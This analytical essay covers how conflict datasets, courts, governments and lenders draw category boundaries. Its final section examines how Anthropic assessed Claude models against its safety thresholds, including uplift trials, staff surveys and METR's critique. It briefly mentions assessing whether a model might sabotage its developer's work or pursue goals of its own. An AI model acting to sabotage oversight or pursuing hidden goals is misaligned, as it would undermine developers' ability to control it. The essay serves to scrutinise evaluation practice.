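Palmer's team re-examined two of the published studies and blamed some of the reversals on how the critics had repeated the analysis. It called the differences that came from the data "rare and modest in scope". The critics replied that the team had reviewed only a minority of their changes. In the summary published with their rejoinder's data, *Replication Data for: The Importance of Correct Measurement* (2021), Miller, Gibler and Little count more than ten thousand changed values that the team had not examined and say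 that both of its replications contained substantial errors. The team had already answered the rejoinder in a two-page note, *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset* (2020), which defended its replications and put the critics' error rate "in context".

The critics were largely right about the list, since the project accepted about three-quarters of the drops and merges they proposed. The argument over the published findings is harder to judge, because each team says the other's replications are faulty. The most useful next step would be for someone outside both teams to rerun the studies with both versions of the data.

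The two teams now maintain separate datasets. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller 2024) offers a replacement that corrects thousands of errors and gives a range of deaths for every conflict. The original project has extended its own list to 2014. *The MID5 Dataset, 2011–2014* (Palmer, McManus and colleagues) discusses some of the hardest cases from the new years and the resulting changes to the coding manual. Publishing hard cases lets later coders see how the team applied the rules as well as the final code.

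### How ACLED and UCDP check their coders

ACLED employs researchers with language skills and knowledge of particular countries, so it has to make sure they all apply the rules the same way. ACLED (2023) describes three rounds of review. The first checks whether each researcher has coded a country consistently. A regional manager then checks consistency across the region, and a global team checks it worldwide.

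ACLED describes the later rounds as checks of inter-coder reliability, but that term usually means agreement between people who coded the same material. A manager who compares one researcher's entries for Kenya with another's for Uganda may notice that they use a category differently, but cannot tell how often the two would have disagreed about the same article. ACLED's account of the process gives no agreement rate.

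UCDP does not appear to publish one either. Its weekly meetings do not measure disagreement, and Vesco and colleagues did not ask coders in their survey how they would code a report.

A basic test of coder agreement would take little work. A second coder could independently read 300 randomly chosen reports, which for UCDP would be well under 1% of a year's reports. If the two coders agreed on 80% of them, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The sample should include reports that the first coder rejected, since otherwise it would miss disagreements about whether an event belongs in the data.

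### Software as a second coder

Software could make double coding cheaper. In 2003, Gary King and Will Lowe found that a program that matched patterns in news text could identify types of events about as well as trained human coders. Language models are more flexible because a researcher can give them the codebook along with the report.

How often a language model's codes match human ones can be a misleading measure of its accuracy, because human coders make mistakes too. Suppose they answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. A model that made no mistakes would match them on only 90% of cases. A model that had learned to copy their mistakes could match them on every case and still be wrong 10% of the time. Experts therefore need to review the cases where the model and the human coders disagree, as well as a sample of those where they agree.

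Running the same model twice is also a poor substitute for a second coder, because if the model misreads a rule the same way both times, the two runs will agree on the wrong code.

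## Governments, courts and lenders that dispute or use the label

Coders usually gain nothing from choosing one label over another, but for a government the label can affect whom its soldiers may lawfully kill and which victims it has to compensate. Labels can also affect which refugees may stay in another country and how a development bank runs its projects. Governments therefore argue for lower labels in some cases and higher ones in others. In 2006 the US government denied that Iraq was in a civil war while tens of thousands of people were dying there. In 2025 it declared an armed conflict with drug cartels whose boats had not fired on its forces.

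### Iraq in 2006

After a bomb wrecked a Shia shrine in Samarra in February 2006, killings between Iraq's Sunni and Shia Arabs rose sharply. Iyad Allawi, a former prime minister, said in March that the country was already in a civil war. President George W. Bush and the Iraqi government said it was not. In November the American network NBC announced that it would call the conflict a civil war, and the White House objected.

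A dispute between the two sides over the death toll would hardly have affected the label. The UN mission in Iraq counted more than 34,000 civilian deaths that year, while Iraqi ministries put the figure at about 12,000. Even the lower figure is about twelve times the 1,000 deaths that UCDP and Correlates of War require for a war.

The White House argued mainly about the definition. Its spokesman, Tony Snow, said a civil war needs clearly defined sides, whereas Iraq's violence came from many groups with different aims. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, told a congressional committee in September 2006 that Iraq met the usual definition, in which organised groups within a country fight to take power or change government policy. Fearon had the better argument, because Lebanon's war of 1975 to 1990 also had many factions, some of which changed sides, and hardly anyone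 denies that it was a civil war.

In January 2007, American intelligence agencies judged that "civil war" accurately described key elements of the violence in Iraq but did not capture its full complexity, which included fighting among Shia groups and a good deal of crime.

Whether the conflict in Iraq was called a civil war mattered politically in the United States, although no law required the country to withdraw if it became one. In August 2006 John Warner, the Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked whether Congress's authorisation of the war would cover an all-out civil war. Voters who had supported removing a dictator might also have been less willing to send soldiers into a fight between Iraqis. Without these consequences, the dispute over the definition would probably have attracted little attention.

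UCDP's categories would not have settled the dispute. UCDP classes a militia's killing of unarmed civilians as one-sided violence, so many of the sectarian killings that led people to speak of civil war would not count towards a war between the government and its opponents. The insurgency against the government was deadly enough to qualify as a war even without those killings.

### Colombia under two presidents

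Álvaro Uribe, Colombia's president from 2002 to 2010, maintained that the country had no armed conflict, only a terrorist threat to a democracy. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), the largest rebel group, had been fighting the state since 1964. In 2005 Uribe's peace commissioner sent foreign donors and aid agencies guidelines that discouraged them from using the phrase "armed conflict".

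Uribe feared that recognising a conflict would give the rebels political standing. That fear had little legal basis, because Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum standards for internal armed conflicts, states that applying it does not change the parties' legal status. But FARC could still have used recognition as propaganda, and foreign governments might have treated its envoys with more respect.

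Juan Manuel Santos, who had been Uribe's defence minister, reversed the policy in 2011. The violence had not become worse, and FARC was weaker than when Uribe took office. That June, Santos signed a law to compensate victims and return stolen land, which covers people harmed since 1985 in connection with the internal armed conflict. He also argued that recognising the conflict gave the army a firmer legal basis for bombing rebel camps. Uribe and Santos agreed on most of the facts, but Uribe worried about what FARC would gain from the label, while Santos wanted to use it to help victims and the army.

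The new law created a boundary problem for individual victims, because it excluded people harmed by ordinary crime. Right-wing paramilitary groups had officially disbanded a few years earlier, but some of their members had formed new armed groups that the government classed as criminal gangs. A family that such a gang drove off its land could lose its claim, even if the gunmen were former paramilitaries. In 2012 the Constitutional Court told officials to interpret the link to the conflict broadly and to resolve doubtful cases in the victim's favour. This approach accepts some invalid claims in order to reject fewer valid ones, whereas UCDP counts deaths cautiously and so risks leaving out some real conflict deaths to avoid including unrelated ones.

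### The legal test and who applies it

International humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight, sets two conditions for an armed conflict within a state or between a state and a non-state group. According to PreventionWeb's *Non-International Armed Conflict (NIAC)*, the non-state parties must be organised, and the violence must be intense enough to distinguish it from riots, banditry and isolated attacks. There is no minimum number of deaths, and the parties' motives are irrelevant, so a drug cartel can be a party to an armed conflict if both conditions are met.

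Judges assess intensity and organisation from lists of factors. In the 2008 Haradinaj judgment of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the factors for intensity included the number and length of clashes, the weapons, the number of fighters, the casualties, the destruction and the number of civilians who fled. All five of HIIK's indicators appear there in some form. Unlike HIIK, the tribunal gave no points and set no cut-offs, so two judges could agree on every factor and still disagree on whether the fighting was intense enough. Its signs of organisation included a command structure, a headquarters, and the ability to plan operations and negotiate.

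The legal test and the death thresholds can give different results, in either direction. A single bomb that kills 25 people in a political campaign can be enough for UCDP to record an armed conflict, but one isolated attack is not enough in law. A short battle can be. In January 1989 a few dozen armed civilians attacked an army barracks at La Tablada, in Argentina, and fought soldiers for about 30 hours. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights concluded in 1997 that the law of armed conflict applied, because the attack was organised, the target was military and the fighting was intense.

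PreventionWeb notes that no central authority decides whether an armed conflict exists. Governments usually make the first judgement about their own fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross forms its own view and often shares it only with the parties. A court may rule years later, but only for the case in front of it. The Geneva Academy, a research centre in Switzerland, monitors more than 110 armed conflicts and publishes its classifications, but nobody has to accept them. Whether a conflict has ended also depends on the facts, so a government cannot settle the question by announcing a ceasefire.

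### The United States and drug cartels in 2025

On 2 September 2025 the United States began air strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs from Venezuela. About a month later, the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict with drug cartels. The label mattered because soldiers in an armed conflict may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, while outside one, officials may kill a suspected smuggler only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life.

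Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said in October that the strikes violated human rights law, and many specialists in the law of war rejected the claim that an armed conflict existed. One objection was that the violence was not intense enough. The crews of the boats were not exchanging fire with American forces, and the drug deaths that the administration stressed came from a product that people buy and take, not from fighting. Critics also doubted that the cartels were organised enough. HIIK describes the Cartel de los Soles, one of the two groups that Washington named, as an "alleged" cartel. Even if an armed conflict did exist, transporting drugs would not by itself make someone a fighter.

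The American claim fails mainly because there was so little fighting. The objections to it do not depend on the cartels being criminals, since a criminal group that fought an army for months could meet the test. Mexico had argued in its dispute with IISS that criminal groups and the use of soldiers do not by themselves amount to an armed conflict, which is legally correct.

The administration also argued for a lower label under a different law, the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress authorises them or extends the deadline. As that deadline approached, a Justice Department lawyer told members of Congress that the strikes were not hostilities under the resolution, because the boats posed little danger to American forces. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the two laws use different terms,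 but the lack of danger to American forces is also a good reason to doubt that there was an armed conflict.

Some of the dispute was about facts. In March, President Trump had invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that lets a president expel foreigners in wartime. According to HIIK, he alleged that the gang Tren de Aragua was invading the United States on the orders of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In May, American intelligence agencies contradicted the claim about Maduro, saying that some members of his government had ties to the gang but that he did not.

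### How HIIK rated the strikes

HIIK raised its rating of the conflict between the United States and Venezuela from a non-violent crisis (2) in 2024 to a limited war (4) in 2025. It counts at least 126 people killed in the strikes, 65 in the Caribbean and 61 in the Pacific. It names the two states as the parties, and ideology and international power as the issues, so its rating does not support the claim of an armed conflict with cartels. A headline that reported only a "limited war" could easily suggest that it does.

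The entry does not give the scores behind the rating, but HIIK's published rules narrow them down. The entry mentions no mass displacement, and 126 deaths over four months and two oceans make it very unlikely that more than 60 people died in one area in one month. Without mass displacement or that many deaths, a month can reach level 4 only if the means of violence get the highest score, which requires heavy weapons and more than 50 people taking part in a single action. Firing a missile at a small boat may involve fewer than 50 people, unless the coder counts the crews of supporting ships and aircraft. HIIK reports that about 4,500 troops were in the region in August and 10,000 by November. A coder who counted only the people directly involved in each strike would probably have given a rating of violent crisis (3).

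The yearly total was also close to 120 deaths, the threshold below which HIIK can downgrade a limited war. With 119 deaths instead of 126, and no displacement, the conflict would have dropped to level 3. All these people died at sea, where bodies can disappear and nobody has a reliable list of who was on board, so an error of seven is plausible.

HIIK also reports that a CIA air strike destroyed a suspected drug dock in Venezuela in December. An attack by one state on another's territory falls under the rules for international armed conflicts, which the Red Cross applies from the first use of force, whatever its intensity. A lawyer could therefore reject the claim that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels and still conclude that it was in one with Venezuela.

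### A casualty ratio for asylum seekers

European Union law gives "subsidiary protection" to some people who do not qualify as refugees. One ground is a serious and individual threat to a civilian from indiscriminate violence in an armed conflict. If the violence is severe enough, applicants do not have to show that anyone would target them personally, because being in the region puts them at risk. The law does not set a threshold for how severe the violence must be.

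Germany's Federal Administrative Court required a calculation first:

risk = civilians killed or injured in the area ÷ population of the area

If the calculated risk was below a minimum, judges did not have to consider anything else. Germany's Federal Administrative Court never stated that minimum. In *Schlussanträge des Generalanwalts Priit Pikamäe*, an independent opinion given to the EU's Court of Justice before it ruled, Advocate General Pikamäe (2021) writes that the German court had held only that a yearly risk of about 0.12%, or 1 in 800, was far too low. According to Baade and Lonardo (2021), in *Quantitative decision-making in subsidiary protection cases*, German courts relied heavily on such calculations for a decade and often refused protection when the risk was below 0.125%. A figure the court had given only as an example of too low a risk thus became a working threshold.

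The ratio is very sensitive to errors in either number. For example, a hypothetical province might have 1.6 million people and 1,800 recorded casualties in a year.

| | Casualties | Population | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official figures** | 1,800 | 1,600,000 | 1 in 889 |
| **After 400,000 people have fled** | 1,800 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 667 |
| **With 450 casualties that nobody had recorded** | 2,250 | 1,600,000 | 1 in 711 |

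The risk is below 1 in 800 on the official figures, but either correction raises it above that level. Pikamäe raises both problems and notes that fighting inevitably makes people flee in panic. The population figure is therefore least reliable where the violence is worst. If officials keep using the old figure, they will underestimate the risk to those who remain.

*CF, DN v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (C-901/19), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2021, concerned two Afghans from the province of Nangarhar. A regional court in Baden-Württemberg had found that they would be at real risk there when it considered all the circumstances, including the many armed groups living among civilians and the lack of any force able to protect them. On the same evidence, it would have to reject their claims if the decision depended mainly on the number of casualties, so its doubts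 were about the rule. Baade and Lonardo say the regional court referred the case to challenge the Federal Administrative Court.

In June 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a country may not make protection conditional on a fixed ratio of casualties to population. Authorities must consider all relevant circumstances, which can include the intensity and duration of the fighting, how organised the armed forces are, how far the violence extends, where the applicant would go if returned, and whether the parties deliberately attack civilians.

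The judges said that a high proportion of victims can establish that a serious threat exists, but a low proportion cannot automatically rule one out. A ratio below the line is therefore not enough to defeat an applicant's claim. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable count, especially one that is more likely to be too low than too high.

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave two main reasons. EU countries must identify everyone who genuinely needs protection, and relying on a single figure of "questionable reliability" could lead them to refuse some of those people. Different national thresholds could also encourage applicants to travel to the country with the lowest one, although the law aims to reduce such movement.

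The second reason is less convincing than the first, because judges in different countries can also reach different results when they weigh a long list of factors, and applicants may move for that reason too. A common EU threshold would have been more consistent, though it would still have excluded people in places where nobody was counting properly. The German government had defended the ratio as objective and verifiable. Pikamäe replied that a threshold is far from objective when one country's authorities set it at their own discretion and never disclose it.

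He also pointed out that asylum decisions are forecasts. A ratio describes past violence, while the applicant would face future violence, and a recent change in a war may be serious before it raises the casualty count. Two months after the ruling, the Taliban captured Kabul and most of the fighting in Afghanistan ended. An estimate based on the previous year's casualties would then have overstated the danger from indiscriminate violence, and it would not have measured the danger to people whom the Taliban wanted to punish.

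The level of violence required for protection can also vary between applicants. In an earlier case, Elgafaji (2009), the EU judges said that the more an applicant can show a personal risk, the less general violence is required. The Dutch government argued that this contradicted the rest of the judgment, but the European Commission called it a "sliding scale", and Pikamäe agreed. On that reading, a journalist returning to a district could receive protection while a neighbour with no personal risk could not, even if the same casualty data were used in both cases.

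### The World Bank's list

For many years, the World Bank published one list of fragile and conflict-affected countries, and its conflict criteria used death counts from both UCDP and ACLED. To meet them in the early 2020s, a country had to have more than 250 deaths in ACLED's data and more than 150 in UCDP's, as well as a minimum death rate relative to its population. Requiring both counts reduced false positives, but a country could stay off the list because one dataset had missed deaths there.

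The Bank replaced that system in July 2026. The World Bank's *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026) describes two lists. The conflict list has 24 countries and uses only ACLED's data. It includes a country if at least 20% of its people live in provinces or similar areas with "elevated" conflict deaths over the previous year. The second list covers countries with weak institutions, meaning those that score below 3.0 on the Bank's own measure of policies and governance. They must also be eligible for the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the Bank that finances the poorest countries. The score is not rounded, so an eligible country that scores 2.996 is listed.

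The Bank changed the rule because, according to its strategy for 2026 to 2030, the previous year's deaths were a poor guide to new risks (World Bank, 2026). Low scores for institutions had also put small island states on the list, although their problems might never lead to violence. The World Bank's *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, the last under the old system, included Tuvalu, Kiribati, Libya and Venezuela in one column and Sudan and Ukraine in another. Libya and Venezuela cannot be on the new list of weak institutions, even if their institutions are no stronger, because they are not eligible for IDA.

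The new conflict rule also has boundary problems. In a country of 10 million people, the threshold is 2 million. If deaths are elevated only in a province with 2.1 million people, the country is listed, but a new census that finds 1.9 million would remove it. Dividing the province in two could have the same effect if the fighting is all in one half. The rule also depends on what counts as "elevated", and the Bank's summary gives no number. The Bank's economists have used a different measure for research. *Fragile and Conflict Affected Situations* (World Bank, 2025) defines a medium-intensity conflict as one with at least 50 deaths per million people, which would be 500 deaths in a country of 10 million, wherever they occurred.

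Relying on ACLED alone makes the list easier for outsiders to reproduce, but it also makes the result depend more on ACLED's coding rules. A war that journalists cannot reach may not raise the count in any province, because ACLED leaves out national death tolls that it cannot break down. The old rule could have missed such a war too, since a high count from UCDP alone was not enough.

Haiti is near another boundary, between political and criminal violence. It was in the conflict column of the old list, and HIIK rated the violence involving its gangs as a war in 2025. The World Bank now says it will not use organised criminal violence as grounds for putting countries on the conflict list, because it has no expertise in law enforcement. Whether deaths in Haiti count therefore depends more on whether someone classifies the gangs as political than on how many people die. ACLED makes that decision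 country by country.

The World Bank uses the list to decide where its projects and risk management have to take conflict into account, and to report results separately for listed countries. Funding also depends on whether the Bank thinks its work can have a lasting effect, so a listed country may get more money, less or the same. Two further categories rest on judgement instead of death counts. A country can be in "acute crisis" even if measured violence is below the threshold. The Bank cannot work through the government there and may have to use other organisations. It may quickly increase funding for a country "in transition" out of a long crisis.

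Yemen is an example of a lender finding a way to fund a country that its usual data might exclude. *Yemen’s FCV Envelope* describes how the country qualified in the 2026 financial year, through an "expanded data pathway", for IDA money meant to keep the Bank engaged during conflict. The name suggests that the ordinary death counts were not enough. Large-scale fighting had declined since a truce in 2022, but the economy had collapsed and rival authorities still divided the country. An extra route like this can include a country that the usual data wrongly leaves out, but it also gives governments and Bank staff more room to argue for the result they want.

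The World Bank will also try to identify countries at risk of conflict within two or three years, using several forecasting systems and its staff's knowledge. It will not publish a formal list, because it fears a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Investors might leave a country the Bank had named, for example, and make conflict more likely. Secrecy should also make staff more willing to report bad news about governments they work with. But outsiders will not be able to check these judgements as they can check the public list, and they will find it hard to detect when a government has persuaded the Bank to play down a risk.

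## Anthropic's safety levels: Claude Opus 4 and the surveys of its own staff

AI developers, like governments, are the first to judge their own case, and they have an interest in the answer because a higher level means more expensive safeguards and sometimes a later release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published test scores that fell close to one of its thresholds. It has also published a staff survey in which almost a third of respondents at first gave an answer that could have raised a model's level.

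### The levels as first written

Anthropic based the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time, which could give some dangerous information but little that a search engine could not. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it had a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic planned to define ASL-4 and above later.

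At first, an ASL described both a model and its safeguards. Version 2.0, from October 2024, used "capability threshold" for what a model can do and kept "ASL" for the safeguards it needs once it crosses a threshold. The chemical and biological weapons threshold already had its "significantly help" wording, but at that time it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed ASL-3 safeguards, which make a model harder to misuse and harder to steal. A model crossed the research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. It then needed strong security and a written argument that it would not cause serious harm by pursuing goals of its own.

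Staff tested each new model against the thresholds, and the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the decision. Anthropic could release a model under ASL-2 if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or with ASL-3 safeguards in place if it had passed one. A model that came close to a threshold without clearly passing it was a boundary case that fit neither description. The policy required Anthropic to treat such a model as having crossed the threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it.

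### The decision on Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the use of ASL-3 as precautionary and provisional. The company had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It had prepared the safeguards early because it expected its next models to face "an increasing risk of meeting this threshold".

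An important piece of evidence was a controlled trial, described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten participants. One group could use only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute compared seven AI developers and found no such trial at the other six.

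Anthropic gives the results in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document released with the model to describe its abilities and safety tests.

| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **Internet only** | 25% | |
| **With Claude Sonnet 4** | 42% | 1.7 times |
| **With Claude Opus 4** | 63% | 2.5 times |

Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 scored below 2.8, but the company judged the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

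That was the right reading of a small trial. If the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 2.8. In a group of ten, that takes only one person scoring 25 points lower. The trial also could not have produced a ratio of 5 for any model, because with the internet-only group at 25%, even perfect plans from everyone else would have given a ratio of 4. So although the trial could help to show that a model was safe, it could not have shown that one was clearly dangerous by Anthropic's own figures.

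Writing a plan is also different from building a weapon. To test something closer to the real task, Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but it described the results as ambiguous when it revised the policy in February 2026. It added that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Correcting last year's death toll in a conflict dataset is still useful when better evidence arrives, but a finding about a model that customers have stopped using is much less useful.

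### From "has it crossed?" to "can we rule it out?"

Anthropic could neither confirm that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold nor rule it out, so the choice of safeguards depended on which of these questions it asked.

| What the evidence supports | Safeguards if the question is "has it crossed?" | Safeguards if the question is "can we rule it out?" |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly below the threshold** | ASL-2 | ASL-2 |
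| **Unclear** | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
| **Clearly above the threshold** | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |

The second question leads to fewer misses and more false alarms. Under the first question, a company that tests badly can keep weaker safeguards because it never finds proof of danger, but under the second it must use stronger ones until it can produce evidence that they are unnecessary. UCDP's cautious counting of deaths has the opposite effect, which is defensible for a historical record because nobody's safety depends on the label for a past year.

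Asking whether a threshold can be ruled out still requires a boundary, now between "clearly below" and "unclear", and this one is harder to locate. Sonnet 4, at 1.7, was clearly below the threshold, while Opus 4, at 2.5, was not. Both scores are under the published limit of 2.8, so the boundary actually used was somewhere between the two scores and depended on how much doubt the company was willing to accept.

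The level also becomes harder to interpret, because a reader who sees "ASL-3" cannot tell whether the model has dangerous abilities or its developer lacks tests good enough to rule them out. UCDP avoids this problem by keeping a separate list of unclear cases. Anthropic publicly explained its reasoning when it released Opus 4, but readers cannot learn it from the label alone.

Precaution was also convenient for Anthropic, which noted that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold and that turning on the safeguards early makes releases simpler. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes a filter on the model's use and limits on outbound data that make the model harder to copy. The filter covered a narrow set of weapons topics, so the safeguards had little effect on most users. If ASL-3 had meant withdrawing the model, Anthropic would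 have had a much stronger reason to conclude that it could rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Anthropic's 2023 policy had promised to define ASL-4 before the company released its first ASL-3 model. Later versions dropped that promise. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The change may have been reasonable, since protecting against trusted employees is very hard. But ASL-3 required less protection on 22 May, when Opus 4 was released, than it had on 13 May, so anyone comparing levels over time would need to know about the change.

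### Asking staff about a junior researcher

The research threshold was harder to test than the weapons threshold. Models now get top marks on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so the company increasingly relies on surveying its own staff. It surveyed researchers about Opus 4 and published more detail for several later models.

| Model | Respondents | Could it replace a junior researcher? |
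|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** (September 2025) | 7 | Nobody thought so |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** (November 2025) | 18 | Nobody thought it had crossed the threshold, but two called it a near-complete replacement |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** (February 2026) | 16 | Five did not choose "unlikely" at first; after follow-up, 15 had chosen it and one had not answered directly |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** (April 2026) | 18 | One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance within three months |

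The survey question changed over time. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic asked seven researchers who had used early versions of the model whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher's work and how much more productive it made them. One estimated a gain of about 100%, five gave figures from 15% to 40%, and one described the effect only in words. Four of the seven thought most of the gain came from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, rather than from improvements in the model.

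By Opus 4.6, Anthropic was asking staff to forecast whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, the company's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools and software around it. A forecast is useful because people find new uses for a model after its release. But it also gives respondents more to disagree about, since two people with the same view of the model may still differ on what their colleagues could build in three months.

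METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the Opus 4.6 survey. Anthropic had used the survey as the main evidence in a risk report published that February, which concluded that catastrophe from automated research was very unlikely. Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer other than "unlikely within 3 months (less than 50% chance)". Anthropic messaged those five directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

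This was not quite true, because one of the five had never directly answered the question, although Anthropic thought that person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) objected that the report had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It expected Anthropic to correct this and withdrew the point from an updated version. UCDP's coders faced a similar choice with unidentified victims in Mexico and recorded them as unknown.

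### The survey as a coding exercise

The respondents were in effect coders, since each looked at a model, applied a written definition and chose a value. Anthropic published that five people had initially disagreed, which is more than HIIK, UCDP or ACLED appear to publish about their coders. The respondents also had more direct experience of the model they were rating than almost any conflict coder has of a war.

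The respondents also had a stake in the result, since all of them worked for the company that wanted to release the model and many probably owned shares in it. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic chose mainly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, who know the tool's limits well but may also be its greatest admirers. These two biases would push the answers in different directions, and the published figures don't show which was stronger.

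METR also criticized the wording. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. It put the most important question under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it plausible that this wording encouraged staff to understate what the model could do. HIIK's keywords for death tolls are vague, but they don't indicate to coders which answer the institute expects.

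A more serious problem was the lowest available answer, "less than 50%". Fifteen people who each saw a 1% chance that the model would qualify would have given the same result as fifteen who each saw a 45% chance. Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out a danger, and a survey that records a 45% chance as "unlikely" is weak evidence for ruling one out. Anthropic also took a precaution with Opus 4.6 by writing a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to what its policy required for models past the research threshold. But the February risk report still presented the survey as evidence that the threshold was some way off.

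The small number of raters was also a problem, though a lesser one. If the 15 people who ended up answering "unlikely" had been a random sample of staff, their unanimity would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with as many as 18% of all staff disagreeing. For the seven who rated Sonnet 4.5, the figure is 35%. More raters were available, since Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for a general study of how AI was changing work at the company.

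More respondents would not help if they all misjudge AI in the same way, and METR had reason to worry about this. In a trial it ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. If the survey's respondents also overrated AI, their low ratings would be more reassuring. But the trial measured effects on the programmers' own work with early-2025 models. Predicting what a newer model could do with better software is a different task, and METR was especially doubtful that people could do it for a model they had hardly used.

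The follow-up was the weakest part. Only the initial answers can measure reliability, because the company had not yet discussed them with anyone. If the five dissenting answers count as a single category, two randomly chosen respondents agreed 54% of the time. After the follow-up, everyone who had answered the question agreed. That unanimity came from the company's questions to individuals, and it says little about how clear the threshold was. (Kappa would not help here, because calculating it takes many cases and there was only one model.)

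Anthropic may well have been right that some of the five had misread the question. But some of the other 11 could have misread it in the other direction, and nobody contacted them. Rechecking only one kind of answer corrects false alarms and leaves misses in place. UCDP's extra searches on conflicts just short of 25 deaths have the opposite bias. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think anyone had been put under strong pressure, but the bias would exist even if every conversation was fair.

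For Mythos Preview, five of the 18 respondents again gave answers that pointed towards the threshold. Anthropic said it suspected the number would fall after clarifying conversations, as it had for Opus 4.6, but this time it did not hold them. Leaving the disagreement visible was an improvement. It would be better still to discuss the question with every respondent, or a random half, and to have someone outside the company interpret the answers as a whole. METR also recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an option such as "less than 1%".

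METR also objected that the survey asked the wrong question, a problem that a more reliable survey would not solve. It argued that AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing a single junior employee. If models did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose the direction, progress could become much faster and the answer to the survey question could still be no.

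Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic had to make its decision before the release, when the evidence from public use did not yet exist.

### How Anthropic rewrote its thresholds in 2026

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the biggest change, replacing the system of fixed levels with regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals. It also separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

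One reason was that Anthropic had difficulty telling whether models had passed its thresholds. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that it could not meet some requirements for higher levels on its own. For instance, protecting a model from the best-equipped states might need a government's help. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply, but thought that would defeat the purpose of having levels.

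The earlier policy had committed Anthropic to hold back a model if the required safeguards were not ready, and version 3.0 weakened that commitment. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, warned that without clear thresholds the danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. This is a drawback of giving up levels, even unreliable ones. A written argument about risk can include more evidence than a threshold can, but a company can more easily adjust the argument a little each time than explain why it still sells a model that has passed a published threshold.

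Some thresholds survived, and their wording kept changing.

| | Earlier wording | Wording by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI research** | Fully automates an entry-level researcher's work (2025); automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top-tier research teams (February 2026) | Doubles the pace of AI progress compared with the time before AI sped it up |
| **New kinds of chemical or biological weapons** | Can "significantly help" those who would make them | Can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |

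Business Today's *AI that can replace entire research teams* (2026) quotes the February wording on research teams, and SiliconANGLE quotes the later wording on the pace of progress. The change in the weapons wording had an immediate effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company said in its August risk report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, a model that may give significant uplift would have been at least a boundary case, and by the reasoning used for Opus 4 it would have been treated as over the threshold.

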